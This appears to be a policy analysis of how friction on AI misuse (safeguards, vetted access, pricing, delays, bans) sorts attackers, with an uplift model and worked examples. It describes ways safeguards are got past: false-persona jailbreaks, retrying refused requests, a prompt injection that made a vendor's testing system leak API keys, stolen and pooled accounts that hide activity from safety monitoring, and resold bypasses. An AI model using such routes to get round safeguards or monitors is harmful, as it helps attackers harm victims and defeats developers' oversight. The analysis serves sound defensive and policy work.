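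Complaints from practitioners became common in 2026. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security weaknesses in his own product. It found one with a one-line fix before the safeguards stopped the work. He objects to handing over a passport and waiting several days for an exemption he might not get, while criminals use models without safeguards. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* warns that security teams that depend on these models for core work cannot tolerate such blocks. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security vendors to combine several models and run open-weight ones themselves.

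Delays matter most during an attack. In 2026, OpenAI's AI tools broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. According to Schneier on Security, Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the attack because both companies limited their models' cybersecurity abilities.

Defenders do have substitutes. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that other AI security tools already rival Mythos and GPT-5.6 at finding and exploiting serious flaws. One firm, Aisle, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, which is very widely used software. Better substitutes reduce the burden of friction on defenders, but attackers may be able to use similar tools.

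Saxe also argues that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organization it likes, so AI has more to offer defenders than attackers. If he is right, friction on AI help with hacking mainly hurts defence. But capable attackers would also gain little by getting past the safeguards, so their ability to do so would be less alarming. Critics who argue both that this friction burdens defenders and that it fails to stop the most dangerous attackers need some reason to think that AI would still add a lot to what those attackers can do.

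### Vetted access as the remedy

AI companies have tried to reduce this burden through vetted access. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous for the public. About 40 more organizations followed. By June the project covered 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

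Access has since become much wider. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now offers recent Mythos models at three levels, and individuals can apply for the lowest:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
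| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

An independent researcher with a paid subscription can therefore apply for a kind of model that only about 50 organizations had in the spring. The researcher must show a government photo ID, describe the work and, in most cases, let Anthropic retain the data. Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized level together with the US government. All three levels prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic admits that its safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users.

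OpenAI announced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In April it added levels that gave users more capable models as they passed stricter checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with the much smaller group to which Anthropic gave access at the time. Since August, OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level cyber safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber. In the tests of advanced requests, the Blue version responded to 2%, hardly more than the public model's 1.5%, presumably because the model's own training still made it refuse. Vetting at the lower level may help with routine defence, but a defender needs Red for advanced work.

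OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. The public version, released in September, reviews code and fixes flaws but does not write exploits. OpenAI gave the full version first to a small group that included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme.

### Who passes the checks

Vetting helps those who can prove who they are, which is usually easier for large organizations. To reach Anthropic's Red Team level, an in-house team needs evidence such as a recognized security certificate or a paid bug-bounty programme that has run for at least a year. A small testing firm can qualify without these if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work, but an individual cannot qualify, however skilled.

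Some supporters of vetted access deliberately favour large organizations. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving the fullest access to "keystone defenders", such as the makers of operating systems and security products. These organizations can use new tools well, they protect their accounts better, and a successful attack on them would harm many others. Their customers could benefit too, since an operating system update can fix a flaw on every computer that installs it. OpenAI lets companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into the security products they sell. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for defenders of essential services. This addresses the cost of the tools, but a small hospital would still need someone who knows how to use them.

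Vetting also does not help an organization that applies only after an attack has begun. Anthropic describes a criminal who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A two-day review would come too late, so vetting mainly protects defenders who anticipated needing it.

Well-resourced attackers might also pass the checks. A state that can spend a year on one operation could register a testing company, hire two certified testers and take on some real clients. MiniMax, another company in Anthropic's distillation cases, has already set up a shell company, with no obvious links to MiniMax, to sell access to US models. A novice could not do this, so vetting, like other friction, can stop poorer attackers while letting richer ones through. But the state's company would have to work under its employees' verified identities, and Anthropic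 would usually retain its data, so the state would run a greater risk of exposure than if it used its own model.

Attackers may find it easier to take over access that someone else has obtained. Members of a group on the chat service Discord reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming conventions and using a contractor's access. Each approved organization adds people whom an attacker could bribe, deceive or hack, and their accounts are worth more than ordinary ones because they have weaker safeguards. Anthropic limits the number of users at its upper levels and requires them to pass background checks. At the Defense level, it currently allows access keys that last up to seven days, long enough for a thief to carry out several attacks as fast as the three-hour one. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting these keys and require login methods that resist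 phishing.

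## The view that bypasses are sold, so friction hardly sorts attackers

A third view rejects the assumption, shared by supporters and critics of friction, that it stops more novices than states. Only one person has to find a way around a safeguard, and that person can then sell it or give it away. Buyers need only the seller's price and some idea of where to look, not skill at jailbreaking or patience with refused requests. With enough buyers, each pays only a small part of what the bypass cost to find, so friction favours people with contacts over people with resources.

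If this view is right, the other two exaggerate the effects of friction. Novices could buy bypasses for most safeguards, so friction would prevent little misuse. It also would not concentrate misuse among states, because few attackers would drop out. An experienced virologist who is bad at jailbreaking could buy a bypass, much as a state could assign staff to the problem.

### What the trade sells

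Bypasses differ in which kinds of friction they remove and in how long they last:

| What the buyer gets | Friction it removes | What ends its use |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Refusals and classifiers | The developer notices it and retrains the model |
| A stolen key or account | Price, identity checks, fear of a ban | The owner or the developer cancels it |
| A resold service | The same, plus the work of finding keys | The developer closes the accounts behind it |
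| An open-weight model | Everything the developer could impose | Nothing, although newer models overtake it |

The public evidence is much better for stolen and resold access than for jailbreaks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough in bypassing the core security of leading models. Some told the model a false story, for example that it was a security expert examining a router. A trick that simple can spread without anyone paying for it.

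### One theft, several kinds of friction

An API key is a code that a customer's software sends with every request so the AI company knows whose account to charge. A session token keeps a user logged in. Anyone who copies either one can use the account.

Anthropic describes how criminals collect access keys. Businesses accidentally leave keys in public code, phone apps, websites and chatbots, and thieves use automated searches to find them. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for passwords and keys. Several criminal groups now seek only AI access. They often sell it through brokers to unofficial resellers, who replace keys as they run out.

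A stolen key defeats several kinds of friction because AI companies attach them all to the account. The owner pays the bill, including any charge for blocked requests, and has already passed any identity check the company required. If the company bans the account or imposes delays on it, the thief can escape the restriction by switching to another stolen key, which costs little or nothing. The company's records also show the owner's name, so an investigation may start with the wrong person.

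Safeguards that examine the request itself still work. The model can refuse and a classifier can block the answer, whoever is paying, unless the API key belongs to a vetted user. Anthropic reports that some groups are trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

The best evidence that access can replace money is a case Anthropic labels GTG-50029. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist built a tool that found exposed keys and spread requests across them, so the attacks blended in with the owners' normal use.

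The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic identified as targets. The stolen data included lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and, from one campaign platform, about 140,000 records that covered people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined this material with older leaks and published a search service on the dark web, where anyone could look up by name people affiliated with the targeted movement.

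A month of work by one person fits RAND's class of skilled individuals, a class with a budget of up to $10,000. The hacktivist needed none of that money for AI. But the case is weaker evidence about people without skills, because the hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and wrote several specialized tools. Claude helped with much of this work, so it is hard to tell how much the hacktivist could have done alone.

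Anthropic concludes more broadly that the main difference between small criminal groups and state-sponsored ones is "no longer sophistication but intent". Its examples are a poor basis for so general a claim, because it chose the most notable cases it had found, which would leave out people who bought a key that didn't work and gave up.

### Accounts in bulk

Attackers can also open accounts faster than a company closes them. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6201, a China-linked group, try to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The script's makers say it also handles verification. Another China-linked group, UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and splits the cost. Free trials cover part of the cost of such operations.

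These state-linked groups used free software that a hobbyist could also have downloaded, whereas critics of friction expect states to win by spending more than others can. Running hundreds of accounts still takes some work, and Google Threat Intelligence Group does not say that UNC6201's attempt succeeded. It does warn that pooling software could be used to resell access and hide each user's activity from safety monitoring. A novice could then buy a place in a pool that someone else maintains.

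In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had already described a "thriving black market" in resold access and stolen keys. It judged that underground AI tools could help attackers do more "despite their limited technical acumen and financial resources". The same account also shows that buyers can be misled. A toolkit called Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Its sellers had combined these with open-source tools under a new name, and advertised the result as a custom, self-hosted AI that could write malware and phishing messages without outside supervision.

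Xanthorox partly supports the view because its customers could use commercial models for crime without opening accounts or knowing which models they were using. But it also shows that part of the underground supply depends on the companies its sellers claim to avoid. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified behind Xanthorox. An AI company that traces a reseller can therefore cut off many attackers at once, including those it could not have found individually.

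Friction also sends honest customers to resellers. According to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions drive people to unofficial services. A researcher who cannot pay from their own country may use the same reseller as a criminal. The honest customers keep the reseller in business and make the criminal's requests harder to pick out.

### The weakest adequate safeguard

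Pooling software makes it easy to switch models as well as accounts. One of UNC5673's tools offers models from different companies through compatible interfaces, so a user blocked by one company can send the next request to another company's model. GTG-50029's software also used different AI models and compared their findings.

An attacker who can choose among several adequate models only has to get past the weakest safeguards among them. If five models could do a job and four had perfect safeguards, the difficulty would depend only on the fifth. One company can therefore make its own model much safer without making attacks harder, especially since the effort a jailbreak takes varies widely between companies. Novices and states can both switch models, so friction separates them less.

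Switching to a less protected model is a disadvantage when the model with the best safeguards is also much more capable. Zhipu's staff, for example, gave up some capability when they moved from Fable to older or less protected models. The loss may not matter for routine phishing, but it could determine whether an attacker succeeds in finding a new flaw in well-defended software.

### Cheated buyers

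The trade in bypasses works less well than it must for the argument to hold. Buyers cannot complain to the police or demand a refund, and many cannot tell what they have bought. Anthropic describes a Russian and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that offered cheap access to Claude. The group sent its customers' requests to a different AI model, and the software it gave them stole their Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers.

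*Real Money, Fake Models* found signs of similar fraud among services that ordinary users rely on. It compared three unofficial resellers with the official services, testing how useful and safe the answers were and which model seemed to have written them. The resellers' answers often differed from the official ones, and some connections appeared to lead to a different model from the one advertised. Three resellers are too few to show how common this is, but buyers cannot assume they will get the leading model they were promised.

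Expertise still matters even for someone who can afford a bypass, because fraud hurts novices most. An experienced hacker can test a service on a problem with a known answer, and may know which sellers other criminals trust. A novice may not notice that a weaker model has written a faulty laboratory protocol, and could spend weeks trying to make it work.

A reseller can also read the requests that pass through its system. A spammer may not care, but someone planning a mass killing would have to reveal the plan to a stranger who might report it or demand money to keep quiet. The attackers who most worry supporters of friction therefore have more reason than spammers or bank thieves to avoid the market. The view is more convincing for cybercrime, where buyers and sellers already know how to find one another, than for a lone person who wants to start an epidemic and has no criminal contacts.

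### Stock that spoils

Jailbreaks lose their value when the developer fixes them. Every sale adds a user whom the developer might notice, so a cheap jailbreak that thousands of people share is unlikely to last long. A seller who wants one to last has to limit the number of buyers and charge each of them more, which again favours rich buyers.

Stolen keys are easier to replace. When an owner cancels one, the thief loses only that key, and businesses keep exposing others. In one scheme that Anthropic describes, criminals pretended to sell discounted access to AI models and persuaded visitors to install software that imitated familiar AI tools. The software stayed on the victim's computer and sent the thieves the new login each time the victim reset the old one.

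Even so, a single key can last long enough for attackers to do harm. Attackers linked to ShinyHunters used one for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed a company that verifies identities. An AI company can cut off a key sooner by looking for sudden changes in how a customer uses an account, although GTG-50029 tried to avoid this kind of detection.

### Models that are not for sale

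The market is also less useful to attackers if it doesn't offer the models with the most dangerous abilities. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group, is the clearest example. It used to break into hotel-booking and financial technology companies, and it sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of data taken from one victim. It then turned to AI companies. It hid instructions in material that one AI vendor's automated testing system processed, which caused the system to disclose the vendor's keys for several companies' models.

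GTG-50020 immediately used those keys to run its own attacks, then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. The stolen keys belonged to Anthropic's customers, and a customer's key gives access only to the models that customer may use.

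The group also defeated identity checks on other online services by tricking people into completing genuine checks and then taking over their verified sessions. A company that introduces passport checks for a powerful model can therefore expect criminals to target the people who pass them. There is no evidence in the case that GTG-50020 got past such a check for an AI model.

Anthropic's wider findings fit this failure. Its cases cover December 2025 to August 2026, and apart from one instance of distillation, none involved misuse of a Fable or Mythos-class model. Attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But Fable 5 had been public for only part of the summer, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected. The Discord group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, so someone with the right contact can occasionally get more access than a professional gang.

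### How long open-weight models leave friction in place

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems for buyers. People who run a model themselves don't have to trust a seller with their requests, and the model keeps working. But the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and friction on closed models can separate attackers only while that gap lasts.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until someone publishes the weights of a better model.

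The estimated lag is longer for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with closed models. The UK AI Security Institute tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put it about four months behind on individual hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to plan a long attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a May estimate of general ability.

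| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the leading US model | 177 days |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best models since January | 4 months on average |

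The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can train a model on public test questions, intentionally or not, which would inflate its scores. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

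Even abilities that developers withhold have become available fairly quickly. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in June, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results for the two models in attacks on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the institute's hardest network.

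Safeguards on open-weight models add little friction. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The authors work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but AISI had similar results with other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

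Running costs still exclude some people. A long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. At advertised prices, it would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. These harder attacks cost roughly $1,000 each, which is RAND's entire budget for a novice's operation but a tenth of its budget for a skilled individual's.

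People who cannot run a large model on their own computer can rent one from a hosting company, which may require payment details and could monitor what they do. Those who need complete privacy may have to wait for a comparable model that runs on their own computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the leading models by a year or less. For people who need that privacy, friction on closed models could last several months longer than the headline lag.

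For many crimes, attackers do not have to wait. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfake campaigns, and found that nearly all could run on consumer hardware with small open-source models. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total on eBay, would meet even the highest estimates. Puri assumed that small models were good enough for these tasks and acknowledges that this is not fully proven. If they are, safeguards on the leading models can have little effect on who commits such crimes.

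When an attack needs a leading model's abilities, the estimates suggest that friction can sort attackers for roughly three to seven months, or perhaps ten if public tests overstate what open-weight models can do. Because closed models keep improving, friction continues to affect attackers, but only those who need abilities developed in the last few months.

Waiting for an open-weight model is riskier for some attackers than for others. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. A hacker who waits may therefore find fewer flaws left to exploit, whereas in biology defenders gain less from the delay. AISI cautions that its hacking results are not evidence about other fields. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the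 non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading models on biology tasks too. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in the test, including biology tasks that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

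## How price, delay and repeated attempts weigh on different attackers

As long as no open-weight model can replace a leading closed one, the effect of friction depends on how much work the safeguards add and how much work each attacker is willing to do. Clymer and colleagues built a simple model of this, which they call an uplift model, to estimate harm from safeguard test results in their example safety case. It covers only novices, but adding a second class of attacker shows how friction can raise well-resourced actors' share of misuse, and how total harm changes when it does.

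### The uplift model

The model estimates the harm that attackers cause in a year through one route, such as making a particular pathogen. It multiplies the number of attempts, *a*, by the damage from each success, *D*, and by the chance that an attempt succeeds. That chance depends on time. The success curve, p(t), gives the chance of success for someone who works on the attack for *t* hours. The distribution f_T(t) describes how long attackers will keep going before they give up. Averaging the success curve over that distribution gives the risk:

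R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all attackers stop after 50 hours, with a 2% chance of success, and the other half stop after 400 hours, with a 30% chance. The average attempt then has a 16% chance of success, so ten attempts a year produce an expected 1.6 successes.

The developer calculates *R* for a world without its AI assistant and again for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the uplift. To get the second figure, the developer first estimates a success curve for the assistant without safeguards, p_pre, and then stretches it. An attacker without safeguards to evade makes *Q* harmful requests an hour, so *r* requests take r/Q hours. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) hours. The attacker makes the same progress as before, only later:

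p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, someone who makes one harmful request every two hours sends 100 requests in 200 hours. If each request also takes three hours of jailbreaking, evasion adds 300 hours, and the attacker needs 500 hours to send the same 100. The evasion time, E(r), keeps growing for an attacker who has only narrow jailbreaks but levels off for one who has a universal jailbreak.

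The published formula for the risk without AI appears to contain a misprint. It uses p_pre, the curve for an unprotected assistant, but under the definitions it should use p_none, the curve for no assistant. With the formula as printed, the uplift would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unprotected one and could never be positive.

Clymer and colleagues measure everything in time, including bans. Testers keep their accounts, but each action that would have led to a ban adds hours to their total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the authors work, offers an interactive version of the model.

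The paper lists six assumptions and acknowledges that some are false, though it says a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. It assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, so friction can make attackers fail but never discourages anyone from starting. It also treats attempts as independent, which stops being true once one attacker sells a bypass to others. Finally, it assumes that attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. That may be reasonable for the paper's novices, who work alone with less than $30,000, but a team could use many more answers.

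### Adding well-resourced groups

One can extend the model by calculating the risk separately for each class of attacker and adding the results. As an illustration, suppose 1,000 novices and 20 well-resourced groups try to misuse an AI model in the same year. Novices would give up after 100 hours on average, and groups after 2,000. Within each class, the chance of giving up in any given hour is the same however long an attacker has worked. The time attackers last therefore follows an exponential distribution, and the share who last at least *t* hours is e^(−t/m), where *m* is the average for their class. Anyone who lasts 200 hours succeeds.

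Without safeguards, 13.5% of the novices and 90% of the groups last long enough. The developer then adds safeguards that take 300 hours to evade, which raises the time needed to 500 hours. In the last column, attackers can buy a bypass that cuts the evasion time to 10 hours.

| | No safeguards | 300 hours of evasion | Sold bypass, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful novices | 135 | 7 | 122 |
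| Successful groups | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Groups' share of successes | 12% | 70% | 13% |
| Expected harm, if a group does 50 times a novice's | 1,040 | 786 | 1,023 |

The groups' share of successes rises from 12% to 70%, even though fewer groups succeed. An evasion time of *E* hours multiplies each class's successes by e^(−E/m), which here leaves 5% of the novices' successes and 86% of the groups'. If evasion takes both classes equally long, it always removes a larger proportion of the less patient class's successes.

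Total successes fall by 85%, but expected harm falls by only about 24% if a group's success does 50 times as much harm as a novice's. The factor of 50 is a guess. A higher factor would make the reduction in harm smaller, but never less than 14%, because the groups' own successes fall by that much.

Friction can only reduce harm in this model because the model leaves out any slowing of defence. In this example, the safeguards' whole benefit would be cancelled if they also hampered defenders enough that every successful attack did a third more damage. If successful attacks by novices and groups were equally harmful, damage would have to rise almost sevenfold to cancel the benefit. The critics' argument about defenders therefore depends heavily on how much more harmful the groups' attacks are than the novices'.

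Selling the bypass removes almost all the sorting. Novices regain most of their successes, and the groups' share returns to about what it was without safeguards. In the example safety case, the developer responds to this trade by buying black-market jailbreaks whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay, and can then train the model to resist them. This would keep cheap jailbreaks away from novices but leave on sale those that only richer attackers could afford.

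A leaked bypass also takes time to do damage. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and in their example the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level. Attempts at misuse take so long that the developer could fix the problem or restrict access first. However, Clymer and colleagues assumed that the leak would not attract new attackers. A group that could finish its attack in days would also leave the developer much less time.

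### What the attackers could do without the model

The table compares a model with safeguards to the same model without them. Comparing the safeguarded model with no release requires a guess about what attackers could do without the model. Suppose novices could not succeed without it, while a group would need 1,000 hours instead of 200. Twelve groups would then succeed even if the company never released the model.

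Releasing the model without safeguards would add 135 successes by novices and six by groups. Releasing it with safeguards that take 300 hours to evade would add seven by novices and about three by groups. If each success by a group does 50 times as much harm as one by a novice, the safeguards remove 59% of the added harm, compared with 24% in the first comparison. However, groups would cause about 96% of the remaining added harm. A developer deciding whether to release a model with safeguards would in effect be deciding how much help to well-resourced groups it could accept.

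### The stubborn minority

Average patience can be a poor guide to how many novices give up. Suppose that 950 of the novices will spend an average of only 50 hours each, and the other 50 an average of 1,050. The overall average is still 100 hours. But 300 hours of evasion now cuts the novices' successes from 59 to 31, a fall of 47% instead of 95%, because nearly everyone who gives up would have failed anyway.

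Economists have studied the same kind of sorting in welfare programmes. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982), "ordeals" are pure burdens, such as tedious paperwork, that applicants must bear to get a benefit. If one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing and another only 10, an ordeal that reduces each applicant's wellbeing by 11 units keeps the first and drives away the second. An ordeal sorts people by how much they want the benefit relative to how much the ordeal burdens them. This helps a welfare office find the people in greatest need, but with AI misuse it leaves the attackers who want the model's help most, whether states or single-minded loners.

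A small hassle can deter casual users far more than committed ones. *Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism* (Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) reports a field experiment in Kenya that compared two ways of giving households free chlorine for treating water, one of which required them to redeem a voucher every month. The vouchers reduced the amount of chlorine that households collected by 60 percentage points, but reduced the share of households with chlorine in their stored water by only one point, because they mostly deterred people who would not have used the chlorine.

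If attackers behave similarly, a company that adds friction could see harmful requests fall sharply while serious attempts hardly change. But treating water is an easy routine, and attacking a guarded model may take far more effort than redeeming a voucher, so the experiment is better evidence about mild friction than about strong safeguards.

### What each kind of friction uses up

The uplift model converts every obstacle into hours, but real obstacles also use up money, identities and secrecy. They differ in how often the attacker meets them and in whether software can deal with them:

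| Friction | When it applies | What the attacker spends | Can software handle it? | What monitors learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage price | Every request | Money | Yes | Payment details |
| Fee for refused requests | Every refusal | Money | Yes | Payment details, failed prompts |
| Identity check | Once per account | A usable identity | Hardly | A name and often a face |
| Slower answers | Flagged requests | Time | Yes, by waiting | Little beyond the request |
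| Suspension or ban | Once per account | Time, or another account | Partly | Possible links to the next account |
| Rewording a refused prompt | Every attempt | Labour or computing | Often | The methods that failed |

A "large" operation can mean one with a large budget or one that sends many requests, and an operation can be large in one sense but not the other. A state team may need ten very good answers, while a small company copying a model needs millions of mediocre ones. A one-time cost takes a smaller share of a larger budget, while a cost on every request takes a larger share from whoever sends more requests per dollar of budget.

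### Price

Fixed charges always take a larger share of a small operation's budget. A hypothetical one-time charge of $200 would use up a fifth of the $1,000 that RAND allows a novice for one operation, but only 0.02% of a criminal gang's $1 million.

Per-use prices can do the opposite. Suppose each exchange with a model costs two cents. A novice who needs 100 answers pays $2, whereas a campaign as large as Alibaba's copying of Claude, with 151 million exchanges, costs about $3 million. A state could afford that, but it is three times the gang's budget. If the company also charged ten cents for each refused request, testing 10,000 variations of a prompt would cost $1,000, the novice's whole budget.

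The value of each request matters too. Spammers earn so little from one email that a small burden on each could ruin their business. Engineers once hoped to stop them by making each sender's computer solve a puzzle before an email went out. Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* that if spammers used their own computers and could charge advertisers 0.1 cents per email, a 43-second puzzle would make most spam unprofitable by limiting each machine to 2,000 emails a day. That limit would have left ordinary people plenty of room, since the average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

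But spammers could also use other people's infected computers and pay nothing. If they had a million such machines, holding spam to 1% of legitimate email would require puzzles that took nearly six minutes each, which would limit each machine to 250 emails a day. That limit was only about four times the number of emails the average sender sent daily. Records from a large British internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would stop a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring the same puzzles of everyone would not work without exemptions for honest senders, which would make the scheme more complex and fragile.

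Stolen API keys create the same problem for AI companies, because the keys' owners and every honest heavy user then pay the higher price. Price would hurt a large operation more than a small one only if the large one needs very many requests, gains little from each and has to pay with its own money. The first two conditions describe copying a model well, but neither describes asking for help with a weapon.

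### Delay

A delay can use up an attacker's paid time, make them miss a deadline or have no effect. Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, calculate the wage cost of attacks on networked devices by multiplying the number of attempts by the delay and the hourly value of the attacker's time. In their main example, an attacker makes 10,000 attempts with an eight-second delay each, decoys add 30% more, and time is worth $50 an hour. Their formula gives a cost of about $1,440, but they print $144, apparently by mistake. They note that states may treat their operators' time as nearly free. They also say their method does not address states with unlimited budgets or attacks that need only one attempt.

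Even $1,440 is probably too high if the process is automated, because nobody has to sit through the eight seconds. Delays waste wages only when people have no other work to do. Suppose a seven-day suspension leaves a gang's ten professionals idle for a 40-hour week. At $50 an hour, the gang loses $20,000, while a lone novice loses no wages. But that is only 2% of the gang's budget, and the novice may give up. The economic study *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting* points out the same ambiguity in aid programmes, where time spent applying costs richer people more money but may reduce poorer people's wellbeing more.

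Paying for extra accounts helps a group get around a delay only if it can ask its questions in parallel. Suppose each of 100 requests is delayed by an hour. If the questions are independent, as they are when copying a model, an attacker with ten accounts can get through them in ten hours. If each question depends on the previous answer, as when someone is trying to find out why a laboratory step failed, extra accounts do not help and the delays add up to about four days.

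Delay can hurt a large operation more than a small one when the work has to be done in sequence and the opportunity will soon pass. This is true of a group trying to exploit a software flaw before users install the fix, but usually not of a novice who wants to make a known toxin.

Companies can also limit how fast customers use a model. OpenAI caps requests and tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, per minute and per day. When GPT-4.1 was current, a developer preparing a product for 500 users asked to skip the gradual increase in these limits. According to Oleksii's *Request for Tier 5 API Access for Load Testing and Production Deployment*, the developer was told that at least 30 days had to pass after the first payment, a wait that money alone could not shorten.

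OpenAI's rate limits now seem to favour customers with money. Cable (2026), in *OpenAI API Rate Limits*, reports that a new organization can send 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute to OpenAI's flagship models. Once it has bought $500 of credit, it can send 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute. A company trying to copy one of these models with 151 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each would need about 210 days on a single account under the lower limits, and about seven days under the higher ones. A novice with 100 questions would not reach either limit.

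*Equitable screening* (Tokarski, 2024) studies how a government can distribute a benefit fairly when payments burden the poor more and waiting burdens the rich more. Using either alone favours one group. Using both gives the government much more control, because it can let people choose between different combinations of fees and waiting times. Giving attackers that choice weakens a safeguard, because rich attackers will pay and patient ones will wait. A developer that wants to slow down both has to require the fee and the wait together, which also places both burdens on honest users.

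### A weaker model instead of a wait

Some safeguards let users avoid a delay or refusal by accepting an answer from a less capable model. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025), a theoretical study of how to allocate goods, explains that lowering quality is usually an inefficient way to screen applicants because the burden falls more heavily on the people who value the good most than on the marginal applicants whom the screening should keep out.

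Downgrading is inefficient for a public benefit but could be useful against misuse. Unlike most friction, downgrading requests to a weaker model could weigh more on the strongest attackers. A state team that needs help with a new weapon loses a great deal, because only the best model may be good enough, while a novice who needs textbook chemistry loses little. Downgrading would also weigh on the defenders with the hardest problems, unless the developer had already vetted them.

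### Repeated attempts

Retrying gives a persistent attacker a good chance even against a safeguard that rarely fails. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account has about a 17% chance of getting through before being banned. If the company does not link accounts, someone with ten has an 84% chance and someone with 25 has a 99% chance. In this example, the number of accounts matters much more than patience, because a patient novice with one passport will probably lose their only account before getting through.

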